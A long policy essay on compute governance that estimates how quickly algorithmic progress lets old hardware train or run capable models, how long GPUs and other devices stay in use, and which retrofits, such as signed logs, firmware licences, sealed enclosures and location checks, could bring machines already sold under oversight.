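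The sixfold figure is uncertain. Estimates based on a single model family range from fourfold progress for Llama 2 to twentyfold for Llama 3.1, and including statistical uncertainty widens the range to a factor of 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that improvements save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but they had too little data to test this.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match an ability falls after someone has first achieved it. For a given score on the Artificial Analysis index, it finds the models from 2023 to 2025 that successively set a record for reaching that score with the least compute, and draws a line through them. Across different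 scores, the compute needed falls by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. The paper's overall guess, which takes other studies into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's figure includes gains from later stages, such as training a model to reason at length. Ho and colleagues exclude models they know to be distilled from other models, while MIRI includes them because, it argues, developers will naturally use existing models to train new ones. Neither method counts the compute used to train the original model as part of a distilled model's compute.

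Somebody training on an old machine would usually be copying an ability that already existed, and could learn from any available model, so MIRI's definition fits this case better. This makes the rate of catch-up progress depend on what other people do. If a treaty stopped frontier training, no better teacher models would appear, and catch-up progress would probably slow once developers had learned what they could from existing models.

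The rest of the disagreement comes from sparse data. MIRI's yearly factors for individual scores range from 2 to about 30,000, which is too wide to take literally. Ho and colleagues tried a similar method in an appendix, got a central estimate of 10 within a range of 2 to 400, and judged it unreliable. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result came from a few inefficiently trained models, such as xAI's Grok 3. When the author removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted this and forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold in the following year, but warned that benchmark tuning makes such figures too high.

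Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is much more sceptical. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer design and one correction to how developers scaled it, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have brought perhaps a tenfold gain in total, or about 30% a year. He expects many other savings to run out, since no chip can exceed 100% of its capacity and no parameter can take up less than one bit. He does think better data have helped a lot.

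Byrnes tests his view on nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2, a leading language model in 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes attributes a factor of about six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100 for software, or 1.9 a year. If memory were not a problem, a home PC with a card a third as fast as an H100 could do the same training in about three days.

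Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold a year for software progress, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Threefold looks too low for catch-up progress on recent benchmarks, and 60-fold relies heavily on a few steep trend lines. Most central estimates fall between threefold and 16-fold, but twofold remains possible, especially for abilities that benchmarks measure badly.

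### Do gains at large scale reach small machines?

All of these estimates would mislead an owner of old hardware if better algorithms mainly helped those with a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that this is the case. The researchers trained small language models, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same result. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed at small scale by a factor of less than 10. Including other studies' estimates for improvements they could not test brought the total reduction to a factor of less than 100, whereas the method behind the threefold yearly figure implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

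Most of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM from 2017 onwards. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one, so its advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extend this trend to a typical large training run of 2023 and estimate a 352-fold advantage for an early Transformer. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data multiplies that gain by another 3.7. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of algorithmic progress may have reduced the compute needed only 20-fold, less than hardware improved over the same time.

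The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the researchers extrapolated their findings across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers did not run experiments on better data, and their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models became widespread.

The study's "small scale" is also far below the compute a patient owner could use. Our gaming card would perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in under two minutes. In a year it would reach 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a quarter of the 1.3 × 10²² that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. If their trend holds, a person willing to train for months would get much of the benefit that large developers got from these innovations. Future innovations might need far larger runs to be useful, in which case they would help less on a single card.

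Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A sequence of modern models trained with increasing compute appears to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers. Progress measured against an old design may therefore not continue from today's models.

Scale dependence would slow down people who secretly train models on old machines, but it would do little to hold back people who use the same machines to run a published model. Developers train published models in data centres, where scale-dependent improvements work best, before releasing them for download.

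### Crossing time

The time until a given old machine can do something that today takes a much larger one is the crossing time. Let *R* be the computing speed the task needs today, *p* the speed of the old machine, and *a* the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. After *t* years the task needs *R*/*a*ᵗ. Setting this equal to *p* and solving for *t* gives:

*t* = ln(*R*/*p*) / ln(*a*)

Suppose that training some dangerous model takes 1,000 H100s today, and that the old machine is the card with a third of an H100's speed. The ratio *R*/*p* is then 3,000. The crossing time is 7.3 years if requirements fall threefold a year, 4.5 years if they fall sixfold and 2.9 years if they fall 16-fold. The table shows the crossing time in years for different amounts of compute needed today.

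| Compute needed today | *a* = 2 | *a* = 3 | *a* = 6 | *a* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 H100-equivalents | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 11.6 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 18.2 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

Nobody knows the value of *R*. It would differ between a model that helps to design a pathogen and one that can take over computer networks, and researchers may only learn it after someone has trained such a model. For scale, 1,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over half of what Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2, a strong Chinese open-weight model from late 2025. Because the formula uses a logarithm, an error in *R* has a limited effect on the crossing date. If the task needs ten times more compute, the crossing comes 2.1 years later at threefold annual progress and 1.3 years later at sixfold. An error in *a* matters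 more, as each row of the table shows.

The formula assumes both machines train for the same length of time. An owner who runs the card for a year instead of 90 days gets about four times as much computation, which brings the crossing forward by about 1.3 years if progress is threefold per year. Ten cards working together would save about two years if their owner could link them efficiently. Limited memory could delay the crossing, because a card may be fast enough for a training run but not have enough memory to hold it.

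The same formula applies to running a model, with different inputs. Byrnes quotes another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, *Price of Progress*, which estimates that the efficiency of running models improves about threefold a year. He thinks distillation explains most of that improvement. At this rate, in 2.9 years the card could do a task that now needs eight H100s. The lag of 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI reports suggests that this can happen sooner when developers make small models for consumer hardware.

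### Is there a floor?

The formula also implies that requirements can fall without limit, which cannot be right. The human brain roughly indicates how little compute general intelligence might need. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to match what the brain does. One of his methods starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough with the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

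Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about the peak speed of a single H100. Our card achieves 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in practice, so ten of them would reach his figure, and even one falls within his range. If the estimate is roughly right, the speed of existing machines does not rule out human-level AI on a desktop computer, but their memory might. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100,000 GB, about 3,000 times what the largest gaming card holds, although a different design might not need to store so much.

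Learning takes far more calculation than thinking. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of thirty. The card would need about 300 years to do the same, or between 3 and 30,000 years across Carlsmith's full range. The example of 1,000 H100s running for 90 days used only 2.3 times the middle figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. If that figure is right and human learning is close to the most efficient possible, training a human-level system could never fall to a single card's level, and the crossing times above would be far too short for this ability. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, however, thirteen cards could do the training in 90 days.

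Byrnes expects the compute requirement to end up very low. He doubts that the compute needed for language models is falling as fast as others claim, but he thinks a different kind of AI will eventually replace these models. He predicts that it will not depend on training data for its capabilities and, if implemented efficiently, will need very little compute to reach general intelligence from scratch. He also thinks researchers tend to get close to a method's efficiency limit quite quickly once they have found the method. The compute requirement would then drop suddenly after the discovery, and the yearly rate of decline measured on language models would not predict the drop.

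However, nobody has built such a system. Byrnes admits that the history of language models is weak evidence for his view of how quickly researchers approach the limit. An Epoch AI writer, discussing a related question, doubts that large savings that need no extra training compute are easy to find, because someone would probably have found them already. The brain is also a questionable guide. Evolution may have supplied much of its useful structure in advance, in which case counting only a lifetime's learning understates the computation needed to start from nothing. If single neurons do more complicated work than Carlsmith's method allows for, his figures are too low. But evolution had to work with living cells and a limited supply of food, so engineers may eventually do better than the brain.

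Even if human-level AI requires a lot of compute, narrower dangerous abilities could require much less. A model could give expert help with a biological weapon or find weaknesses in software without matching people at everything else.

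## How fast old computers leave use

The crossing times worked out above range from about one to eighteen years, and how much they matter depends on how many of today's machines will still work by then. Waiting for unmonitored computers to be replaced is the least intrusive way to deal with them, because only new machines have to change. But it is slow, because manufacturers first have to design chips with a working oversight mechanism and begin selling them. The new chips then take a few years to outweigh the old ones, and it takes much longer for the last old chips to break or be scrapped. Most published timelines stop when new chips outweigh old ones. That makes sense for overseeing frontier training, but universal oversight isn't possible until the old machines are out of use.

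### Designing and selling governed chips

Later writers mostly take their estimates of design time from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper estimates that leading chip firms could build suitable mechanisms with 18 months to four years of technical effort. The main difficulty is stopping owners from physically tampering with the mechanisms.

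How long this takes depends on who the mechanism has to resist. CNAS suggests starting with chips on which tampering leaves permanent marks, which may be enough if inspectors visit occasionally, and working towards tamper-proof chips in later generations. The first kind could be enough for data centres, but a universal regime would need tamper-proof chips because inspectors will not look inside a billion home computers.

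*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* takes about a year off the estimate for the most secure designs to allow for progress since 2024, but this is a guess. The essay notes that chip companies have not led the recent work on tamper-proofing, though CNAS seems to have assumed they would, and that there is little public information on how the newest prototypes compare with what CNAS had in mind.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that adding a mechanism to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They call this estimate rough because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedule, though some sources say that a major change to a chip's architecture takes three years from design to rollout. The estimate starts when the manufacturer begins actively working on the change, so it excludes any time that governments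 spend persuading or compelling the manufacturer.

Some mechanisms require new chips because they are built into the processor's circuits and cannot be added to a finished chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block would stop an essential operation, such as routing data, unless the chip's owner kept obtaining new licences from an authorising body. To get around this, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the area of an H100, so space is not a serious obstacle.

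Petrie's design also includes a way to make future chips easier to retire than present ones. In one variant, each block permanently burns one bit of memory whenever it accepts a licence, and 2,000 bits are enough for daily licences over five years. Such a chip would presumably stop working once it ran out of bits. Chips already in use have no such limit, so anyone who wants them retired has to wait for them to fail.

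Governments could shorten the wait, as CNAS suggests, by requiring the security features on powerful AI chips early and leaving them unused until there was a reason to use them. Chips with these features would then accumulate while the political argument about using the features continued. Owners would still have to trust that nobody would switch the features on without good cause, and that trust may be hard to achieve for the same reasons the Clipper chip failed.

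### How new chips displace old ones

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an old generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Adding the design time gives a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari instead adds four years for sufficiently widespread deployment to the 18 months to four years of development, and describes the total as "6 to 8+ years", although the parts add up to 5.5 to 8. If manufacturers had begun work in October 2026, Petrie and Aarne's range would run from mid-2030 to late 2034, and the sum of Ansari's parts from spring 2032 to late 2034. The two estimates are not independent, because Aarne co-wrote the work behind both.

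Both ranges end uncomfortably late. Petrie and Aarne wanted mechanisms ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies were planning massive data-centre construction between 2025 and 2030, and developers may still be using that hardware afterwards. Ansari worries that governments can impose mechanisms on new chips only while a few firms make nearly all the advanced ones. That leverage has eroded by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. With the longer development times, governed chips would become widespread only after the pessimistic date.

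Past generations give a better idea of how new chips displace old ones. Epoch AI has estimated the combined speed of Nvidia's AI chips by generation for each quarter up to the end of 2024. The Ampere generation first appears in the estimates in spring 2020. It supplied about half of the total a year later and 79% after two years. Hopper chips first appear in early 2023. They also took a year to reach about half, and by the end of 2024 they supplied 77%.

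New chips take over this quickly mainly because buyers keep adding so much compute. Total computing power from Nvidia's AI chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. Suppose that every chip sold after a certain date has a working mechanism, and that the total grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the older chips' share of the total is at most:

share = 1/*g*ᵗ

At 2.3-fold annual growth, the older chips fall to a tenth of the total in 2.8 years. This takes 1.9 years at 3.3-fold growth and 5.7 years at 1.5-fold growth. Petrie and Aarne warn that their estimate would lengthen if growth slowed. They doubt that the current pace can continue past 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

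The formula also assumes that manufacturers stop selling the old design when they launch the new one. Nvidia kept selling Volta chips after it launched their successor, Ampere. The combined speed of Volta chips grew by about 40% in the three quarters after Ampere chips first appear in Epoch AI's data. A rule would therefore have to stop sales of old designs and require the mechanism in new ones.

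New chips would also displace old ones more slowly where buyers can't get the latest generation. Petrie and Aarne raise the case of countries that export rules bar from buying Nvidia's newest chips. Developers there would have good reason to keep older accelerators running, so the world average could overstate how far the transition had gone in the countries where a treaty partner most wanted assurance.

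### Share and quantity

Old chips can become a small share of AI compute while nearly all of them still work. If the stock of AI compute grew 3.3-fold a year, it would be 36 times as large after three years, and the chips in use today would make up about 3% of it. If those chips were all new now and their lifetimes followed AI Impacts' middle assumption, about 98% of them would still work by then. Of the roughly 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026, owners would still have about 30 million. If the stock grew 2.3-fold a year instead, the old chips' share would be about 8%, but their number would be the same.

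Epoch AI's estimates show the same thing happening to Ampere chips. Their share of Nvidia's AI compute fell from 87% at the end of 2022 to 21% two years later, although their combined speed rose from 7.4 × 10²⁰ to 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s because buyers added more of them than others retired. Volta's share fell from 96% at the end of 2019 to 2% at the end of 2024, but about three quarters of its peak computing power remained. These data are a weak guide to how long chips last, because the total for the older Pascal generation does not change between mid-2018 and the end of 2024. It seems unlikely that owners retired none of those chips in six years, so the estimates probably miss a good deal of scrapping.

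Old computers' falling share of total compute matters for data-centre oversight, because frontier training takes a large part of the world's newest compute. It does not hinder someone running a downloaded model on one old machine, and the spread of newer chips may even help them, since old chips get cheaper.

### How long chips keep working

Little good data exists on how long GPUs last. AI Impacts' middle estimate is a mean of six years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, based on anecdotal claims that GPUs usually last five years with heavy use and seven or more with moderate use. Its low estimate of three years comes from a study of Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

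The Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, is still the best-documented case. It got most of its computing power from 18,688 GPUs. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation. Engineers had to rework the GPUs three times, twice on the mechanical assembly and once on the circuit boards. Reliability depended strongly on how well each GPU got rid of its heat.

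Later statistical work on the same records suggests that most of the GPUs were sturdier than the three-year figure implies. *SSH-Net* (2026) examines the first failure of each GPU in a cleaned version of the data. This version covers 19,319 GPUs, more than the machine held at once because some were replacements. Of these, 1,127 first failed by losing connection to the host computer and 3,093 by having a memory error that the GPU could detect but not correct, which together make up 22%. The other 78% had neither kind of failure while they were tracked.

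If all the GPUs had run for six years, 22% would correspond to a failure rate of about 4% a year, and at that rate half of them would last 17 years. The true rate was higher, because many GPUs were in the machine for less time. But a GPU can stay in use after its first failure, and some Titan nodes failed several times. The rework may also explain part of the gap between this result and the three-year lifetime, because a GPU that engineers replace during a rebuild leaves service early even if it still works.

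Each of Titan's cabinets held GPUs in three stacked cages, and *SSH-Net* finds that GPUs in the top cage had lower survival rates than those in the bottom one. Sean Goedecke, a blogger who argues that AI GPUs last longer than the three years often assumed, explains that fans pushed cold air in from below, so the air reaching the top cage had already been warmed by the other GPUs.

Goedecke's other main example is Titan's successor, Summit, which ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024. He found no evidence that the laboratory had to buy a second set. He also cites an anonymous online comment about a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years. Neither is a measured survival curve, but a machine of Summit's size could hardly have run for six years if most of its GPUs had failed after three.

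Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* cites an unnamed Google architect who gave a much lower figure, one to three years, and said that GPUs would last longer if they were used less. Modern accelerators draw several times as much power as Titan's GPUs did, so they may well wear out sooner. But one anonymous remark is weak evidence for a general rule, and data centres may also retire GPUs that still work, for example when a newer chip does more work for the same electricity.

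Large training runs offer another check, and they put GPUs under some of the hardest conditions they face. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the work roughly 200 times in 54 days. That is about one fault for every 80 GPUs over the run, or an annual rate of 8 to 9%. If every fault had destroyed a GPU and the rate had stayed constant, half the GPUs would still have been working after about eight years. Many such faults need only a reset or a repair, so the share of GPUs lost was probably lower. However, a run lasting a few weeks can't show how quickly GPUs wear out with age.

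These cases don't quite match the machines that would be a problem for universal oversight. A data centre retires a GPU when it becomes unreliable or too expensive to run. Someone hiding a few cards for later misuse can keep them cool, run them slowly or leave them switched off, and can replace a broken fan. And if they bought twenty cards, two that still worked would be enough.

### Where retired chips go

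Computers can stay in use after they leave a data centre. Operators regularly switch off hardware that still works because newer hardware is better value. Titan was still among the world's ten fastest supercomputers in November 2018, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023), and its laboratory decommissioned it in summer 2019.

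Some of those chips end up on the second-hand market. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article recommends buying data-centre GPUs that are a few generations old, such as Nvidia's P100, because they cost very little. The P100 belongs to the 2016 Pascal generation and has 16 GB of memory, enough to run many of the small open-weight models discussed above.

Resale can make oversight harder. While an accelerator sits in a large data centre, inspectors can find it through the building's power supply and the operator's records. Once a dealer sells it online to someone who keeps it at home, it becomes another unmonitored computer. Faster turnover in data centres could therefore increase the number of hard-to-find machines for some years, unless operators had to destroy the accelerators they retired.

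Rules on new chips could also lengthen the lives of old ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that rules that raise too many false alarms or cost too much to comply with would push users towards ungoverned alternatives. Old accelerators are the most obvious of these. If people came to prefer chips without licences or reporting, second-hand prices would rise, and owners would have reason to repair cards they now throw away. Lifetimes measured before such rules took effect would then underestimate how long old chips stay in use afterwards.

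### The last machines

The average lifetime is a poor guide to when the last machines will fail. Suppose 100 million graphics cards are sold at the same time and half of them last at least six years. If lifetimes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, as AI Impacts assumed, most of the cards fail between four and eight years after the sale. After twelve years, which is four standard deviations beyond the mean, only about 3,000 cards are left.

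If each card instead has the same chance of failing every year, regardless of age, that chance must be about 11% for half the cards to still work after six years. Half of the survivors fail in the next six years, so a quarter of the original cards, or 25 million, still work after twelve years. The table compares these two assumptions with a normal distribution that has twice the spread.

| Years after the last sale | Normal, spread of 1.5 years | Normal, spread of 3 years | Constant failure rate |
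|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98 million | 84 million | 71 million |
| 6 | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| 9 | 2.3 million | 16 million | 35 million |
| 12 | About 3,000 | 2.3 million | 25 million |
| 15 | None | 135,000 | 18 million |

The last card fails after about 14 years with the narrow normal distribution, and after about 160 years with a constant failure rate. All three assumptions have the same median, so researchers could not distinguish between them by finding that half of all cards still work after six years.

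Real lifetimes probably combine both patterns. Fans, solder and capacitors wear out, so many cards fail at around the same age, but accidents and power surges can destroy a card at any age. A constant failure rate overstates how long cards in daily use survive, since few people expect a 40-year-old card to be as dependable as a new one. The narrow normal distribution understates the number of old cards that still work, because it assumes that all 100 million are used in similar ways. If one card in a hundred went into storage or light use and had a median life of twelve years, 500,000 of those cards would still work twelve years after the sale, compared with the 3,000 that the simple calculation gives.

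The example also starts the clock at the last sale, which never comes for gaming cards if the rules exempt them.

### Phones and PCs

Owners replace phones and PCs faster than the hardware wears out. People in rich countries buy a new phone roughly every three or four years and a new PC about every five. The old device often goes to a relative or a buyer in a poorer country, or sits unused in a drawer. Replacement cycles therefore set only a lower limit on how long a device may remain usable.

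Prices also affect these cycles. Demand from AI data centres contributed to a shortage of memory chips in 2026, which made new phones, PCs and graphics cards more expensive. This gives owners a reason to keep the ones they have and probably slows turnover, though by how much is unclear. The effect may disappear when memory production catches up.

Two earlier transitions show what happens when someone tries to speed up the replacement of old devices. The first was the switch to phones that emergency services can locate. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let mobile carriers meet its location rules through the handset. Carriers that chose this option had to make all newly activated phones locatable by the end of 2002 and have 95% of their customers using such phones by the end of 2005. Several carriers missed the final deadline, and in 2007 the FCC moved to fine three of them.

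Conditions for this rule were close to ideal. Phones were improving fast, and carriers often subsidised new ones. Phones have to identify themselves to the network before they can make calls, so carriers could see which customers still had old models and offer them replacements. Even so, the regulator allowed three years after the last ungoverned sale and aimed for only 95%. Graphics cards can run without a carrier's permission, and a universal regime would also have to cover the remaining 5%. With 300 to 600 million gaming cards, that is 15 to 30 million cards.

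The end of support for Windows 10 was more closely linked to hardware security. Microsoft released Windows 11 in 2021 and officially required a PC to have a recent version of the Trusted Platform Module, a component that stores cryptographic keys and can attest to what software a machine has loaded. Many older PCs had no suitable module or failed other requirements. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, ten years after its release, when hundreds of millions of PCs were still running it.

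Those PCs kept working after support ended. Some owners upgraded or bought new machines, while others signed up for extended security updates, installed a different operating system or carried on without updates. When Microsoft withdraws support, an old PC becomes riskier to use online, but its owner can still run a downloaded AI model offline. Ending support for old hardware would therefore mostly retire machines owned by cautious, law-abiding people.

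### The comparison with CFCs and leaded petrol

*The Open-Weight Paradox* supports its claim that rules for new chips are enough with two environmental successes. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments also phased out leaded petrol. Both transitions took years and worked without anyone collecting all the old equipment. The paper also compares hardware rules to door locks, which are worth having even though they don't stop every burglary.

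The comparison is persuasive for data-centre AI chips, the paper's subject, and the Ampere figures support it. It fails when extended to all capable computers.

Environmental rules on CFCs and leaded petrol cut off supplies that old equipment consumed, whereas an old graphics card needs only electricity. A leaking refrigerator eventually needed more CFC gas, and a car needed petrol every week. Once suppliers stopped selling CFCs and leaded petrol, old equipment had to switch to a substitute or stop running.

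Even with that advantage, the CFC rules did not end emissions quickly. Rich countries ended almost all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, but old refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam went on leaking the gases for decades. The ozone layer could begin to recover anyway, because the damage depends on the total amount of gas in the atmosphere. Each leftover refrigerator adds a tiny amount, so stopping 99% of the leaks prevents about 99% of the continuing harm.

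If a single misused computer is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk can stay high even after most unmonitored computers are gone. Suppose, for illustration, that each unmonitored card has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being used to cause a catastrophe. With 100 million cards, we would expect 100 catastrophes a year. Removing 99% of the cards leaves a million, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is still 63%. With the 25 million cards that survive twelve years under a constant failure rate, a catastrophe is almost certain. With 3,000 cards, the chance is 0.3%.

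So reducing the stock does eventually reduce the risk, even when one machine is enough, but it may do very little until nearly all the machines are gone. If the yearly chance of misuse were one in a billion for each card instead, 100 million cards would produce a 10% risk each year, and removing 99% of them would cut it to 0.1%. The environmental comparison would then be a good one. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how likely misuse is for each machine, which nobody knows.

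The calculation also assumes that every card is equally likely to be misused. But a person who has decided to cause harm will look for a suitable machine, and removing other people's cards does not stop them as long as one is for sale. The number of remaining cards affects such a person mainly through price and availability. A fall from 100 million cards to a million might make little difference, but a fall to 3,000 would probably force them to find a collector willing to sell.

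Unlike old refrigerators and cars, an old graphics card can become more dangerous as it ages, because better models come out that it can run. The supply of new open-weight models is the closest thing the card has to fuel, but a downloaded model isn't used up like petrol and can run indefinitely.

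## Adding oversight to machines already sold

Waiting for old computers to wear out could take decades, so several proposals would retrofit them, which means adding oversight features after sale. Options for AI accelerators range from software, which is quick to install, to sealed metal enclosures, which are slow. Petrie and Aarne find that the quick options depend on the chip's existing security, which a determined owner can often bypass.

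### Software on the host computer

Each accelerator takes its instructions from an ordinary processor in the same server, called the host. Software on the host can log the programs and data that the host sends to the accelerator. To stop the owner from faking this log, the host runs the software in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that can prove what it is running. Keys inside the host and the accelerator sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key signs everything the owner loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were building such systems in 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne.

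Oversight through trusted execution environments requires recent processors and the owner's cooperation, but no new parts. In April 2025, Nvidia's version worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers also sometimes find serious flaws in these environments that an attacker can exploit without opening the machine.

A more basic weakness is that the signed log covers only the work an owner chooses to do under supervision. The owner can restart the server with ordinary software and leave no log. Petrie and Aarne conclude that software can verify how someone used a machine but cannot stop them from using it in other ways. They think this may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major cheating effort from its own government.

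Data centre operators can also infer what a machine is doing from outside signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, although nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and memory accesses. These are the cheapest basis for metering, but Ansari rates them the weakest against a dishonest owner because engineers designed them for debugging.

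### Signed firmware

Firmware is harder to replace than ordinary software. A device with secure boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Some devices also have rollback protection, in which the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and will not run older firmware. Once the owner of such a chip has installed firmware with an oversight feature, they cannot easily go back to the version without it.

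Firmware could also enforce rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update might make an existing accelerator stop working unless it regularly received a new licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The regulator could check signed logs of the previous period's work before issuing each licence. An owner who ran unlogged jobs would leave a gap in the logs and could lose the use of the chip. Nvidia's GPUs may well have room for this code, since each reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors for jobs such as security and chip management.

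The manufacturer has to cooperate, because nobody else can sign the firmware. The owner also has to cooperate at least once, by installing the update. Rollback protection only stops people from removing it afterwards, so someone who keeps an old server offline for later misuse can leave its firmware unchanged. Regulators could make the update a condition of repairs, software support or space in a commercial data centre, but like the end of support for Windows 10, this would mostly affect law-abiding owners.

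Physical access is another problem. Attackers have used electrical interference to fool the signature check on devices that lacked protection against it. Many modern chips have such protection, but manufacturers cannot add every form of it to a finished chip by changing its code.

### Replacement parts

A retrofit can also add a separate processor to the server to check the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne call this a guarantee processor. It runs its checks locally and gives the owner a signed certificate to show others, so details of the model need not leave the building. Because it is simpler than an accelerator, its makers could publish the design for outside experts to inspect.

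A guarantee processor could go in the network card that links a server to the rest of the data centre. In a large training run, the chips send their results to one another through these cards, so the processor could measure the run or limit how many chips take part. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 cards can already process up to 800 gigabits a second, and operators can use another maker's card instead, as Amazon is doing in its version of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

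A network card is much less useful for catching someone who runs a model inside a single server, because little more than text passes in and out. The card can in principle read the accelerator's memory directly. But as of 2025 Nvidia's confidential-computing mode blocked other companies' devices from doing this, and a sophisticated owner might be able to feed the card false data.

The server's management module is easier to replace, because in some recent designs it plugs in like an expansion card. It already has access to information such as power use, but the accelerator's data does not flow through it, so its readings are easier to fake. Both kinds of replacement require a server maker or operator to allow the change and a technician to open every machine.

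### Sealed enclosures

An owner who can open the server can also remove the guarantee processor, so the strongest retrofits add a physical barrier. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one disables the accelerator before an intruder can reach the keys. Tamper-evident enclosures are simpler because they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism, but they work only if someone inspects them. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and continuous video in a similar way. Some Cold War seals turned out to be beatable, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

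Companies have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for decades to protect small cryptographic processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under the US government's standard. AI accelerators give off far more heat than these processors, so engineers would have to adapt the enclosures to allow cooling while still blocking tools.

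Sealing also makes repairs harder. Meta reported a fault rate of 8 to 9% a year for its H100s. At that rate, about half of sealed servers with eight GPUs would have at least one fault within a year. Many faults need only a reset, but some would force the operator to break the seal with an inspector present or to run the server with a dead chip.

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept a cost increase of only 1 or 2%, but would accept about 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong support from top leaders. They do not estimate what an enclosure would cost for a server already in use. Installing one also requires knowing where the server is and having the right to enter the premises.

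### Checking where a chip is

The retrofit closest to wide use is location verification, which governments want mainly to catch smugglers. Satellite positioning works badly for this because its signals are too weak to pass through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative that measures signal delay.

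A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. To stop the owner from replaying an old answer, the message can include a fresh random number. The chip signs its reply with its private key, and the landmark checks the signature and notes how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres therefore has an upper limit:

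*d* ≤ 300 × *t* / 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from it in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 km of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 12 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China.

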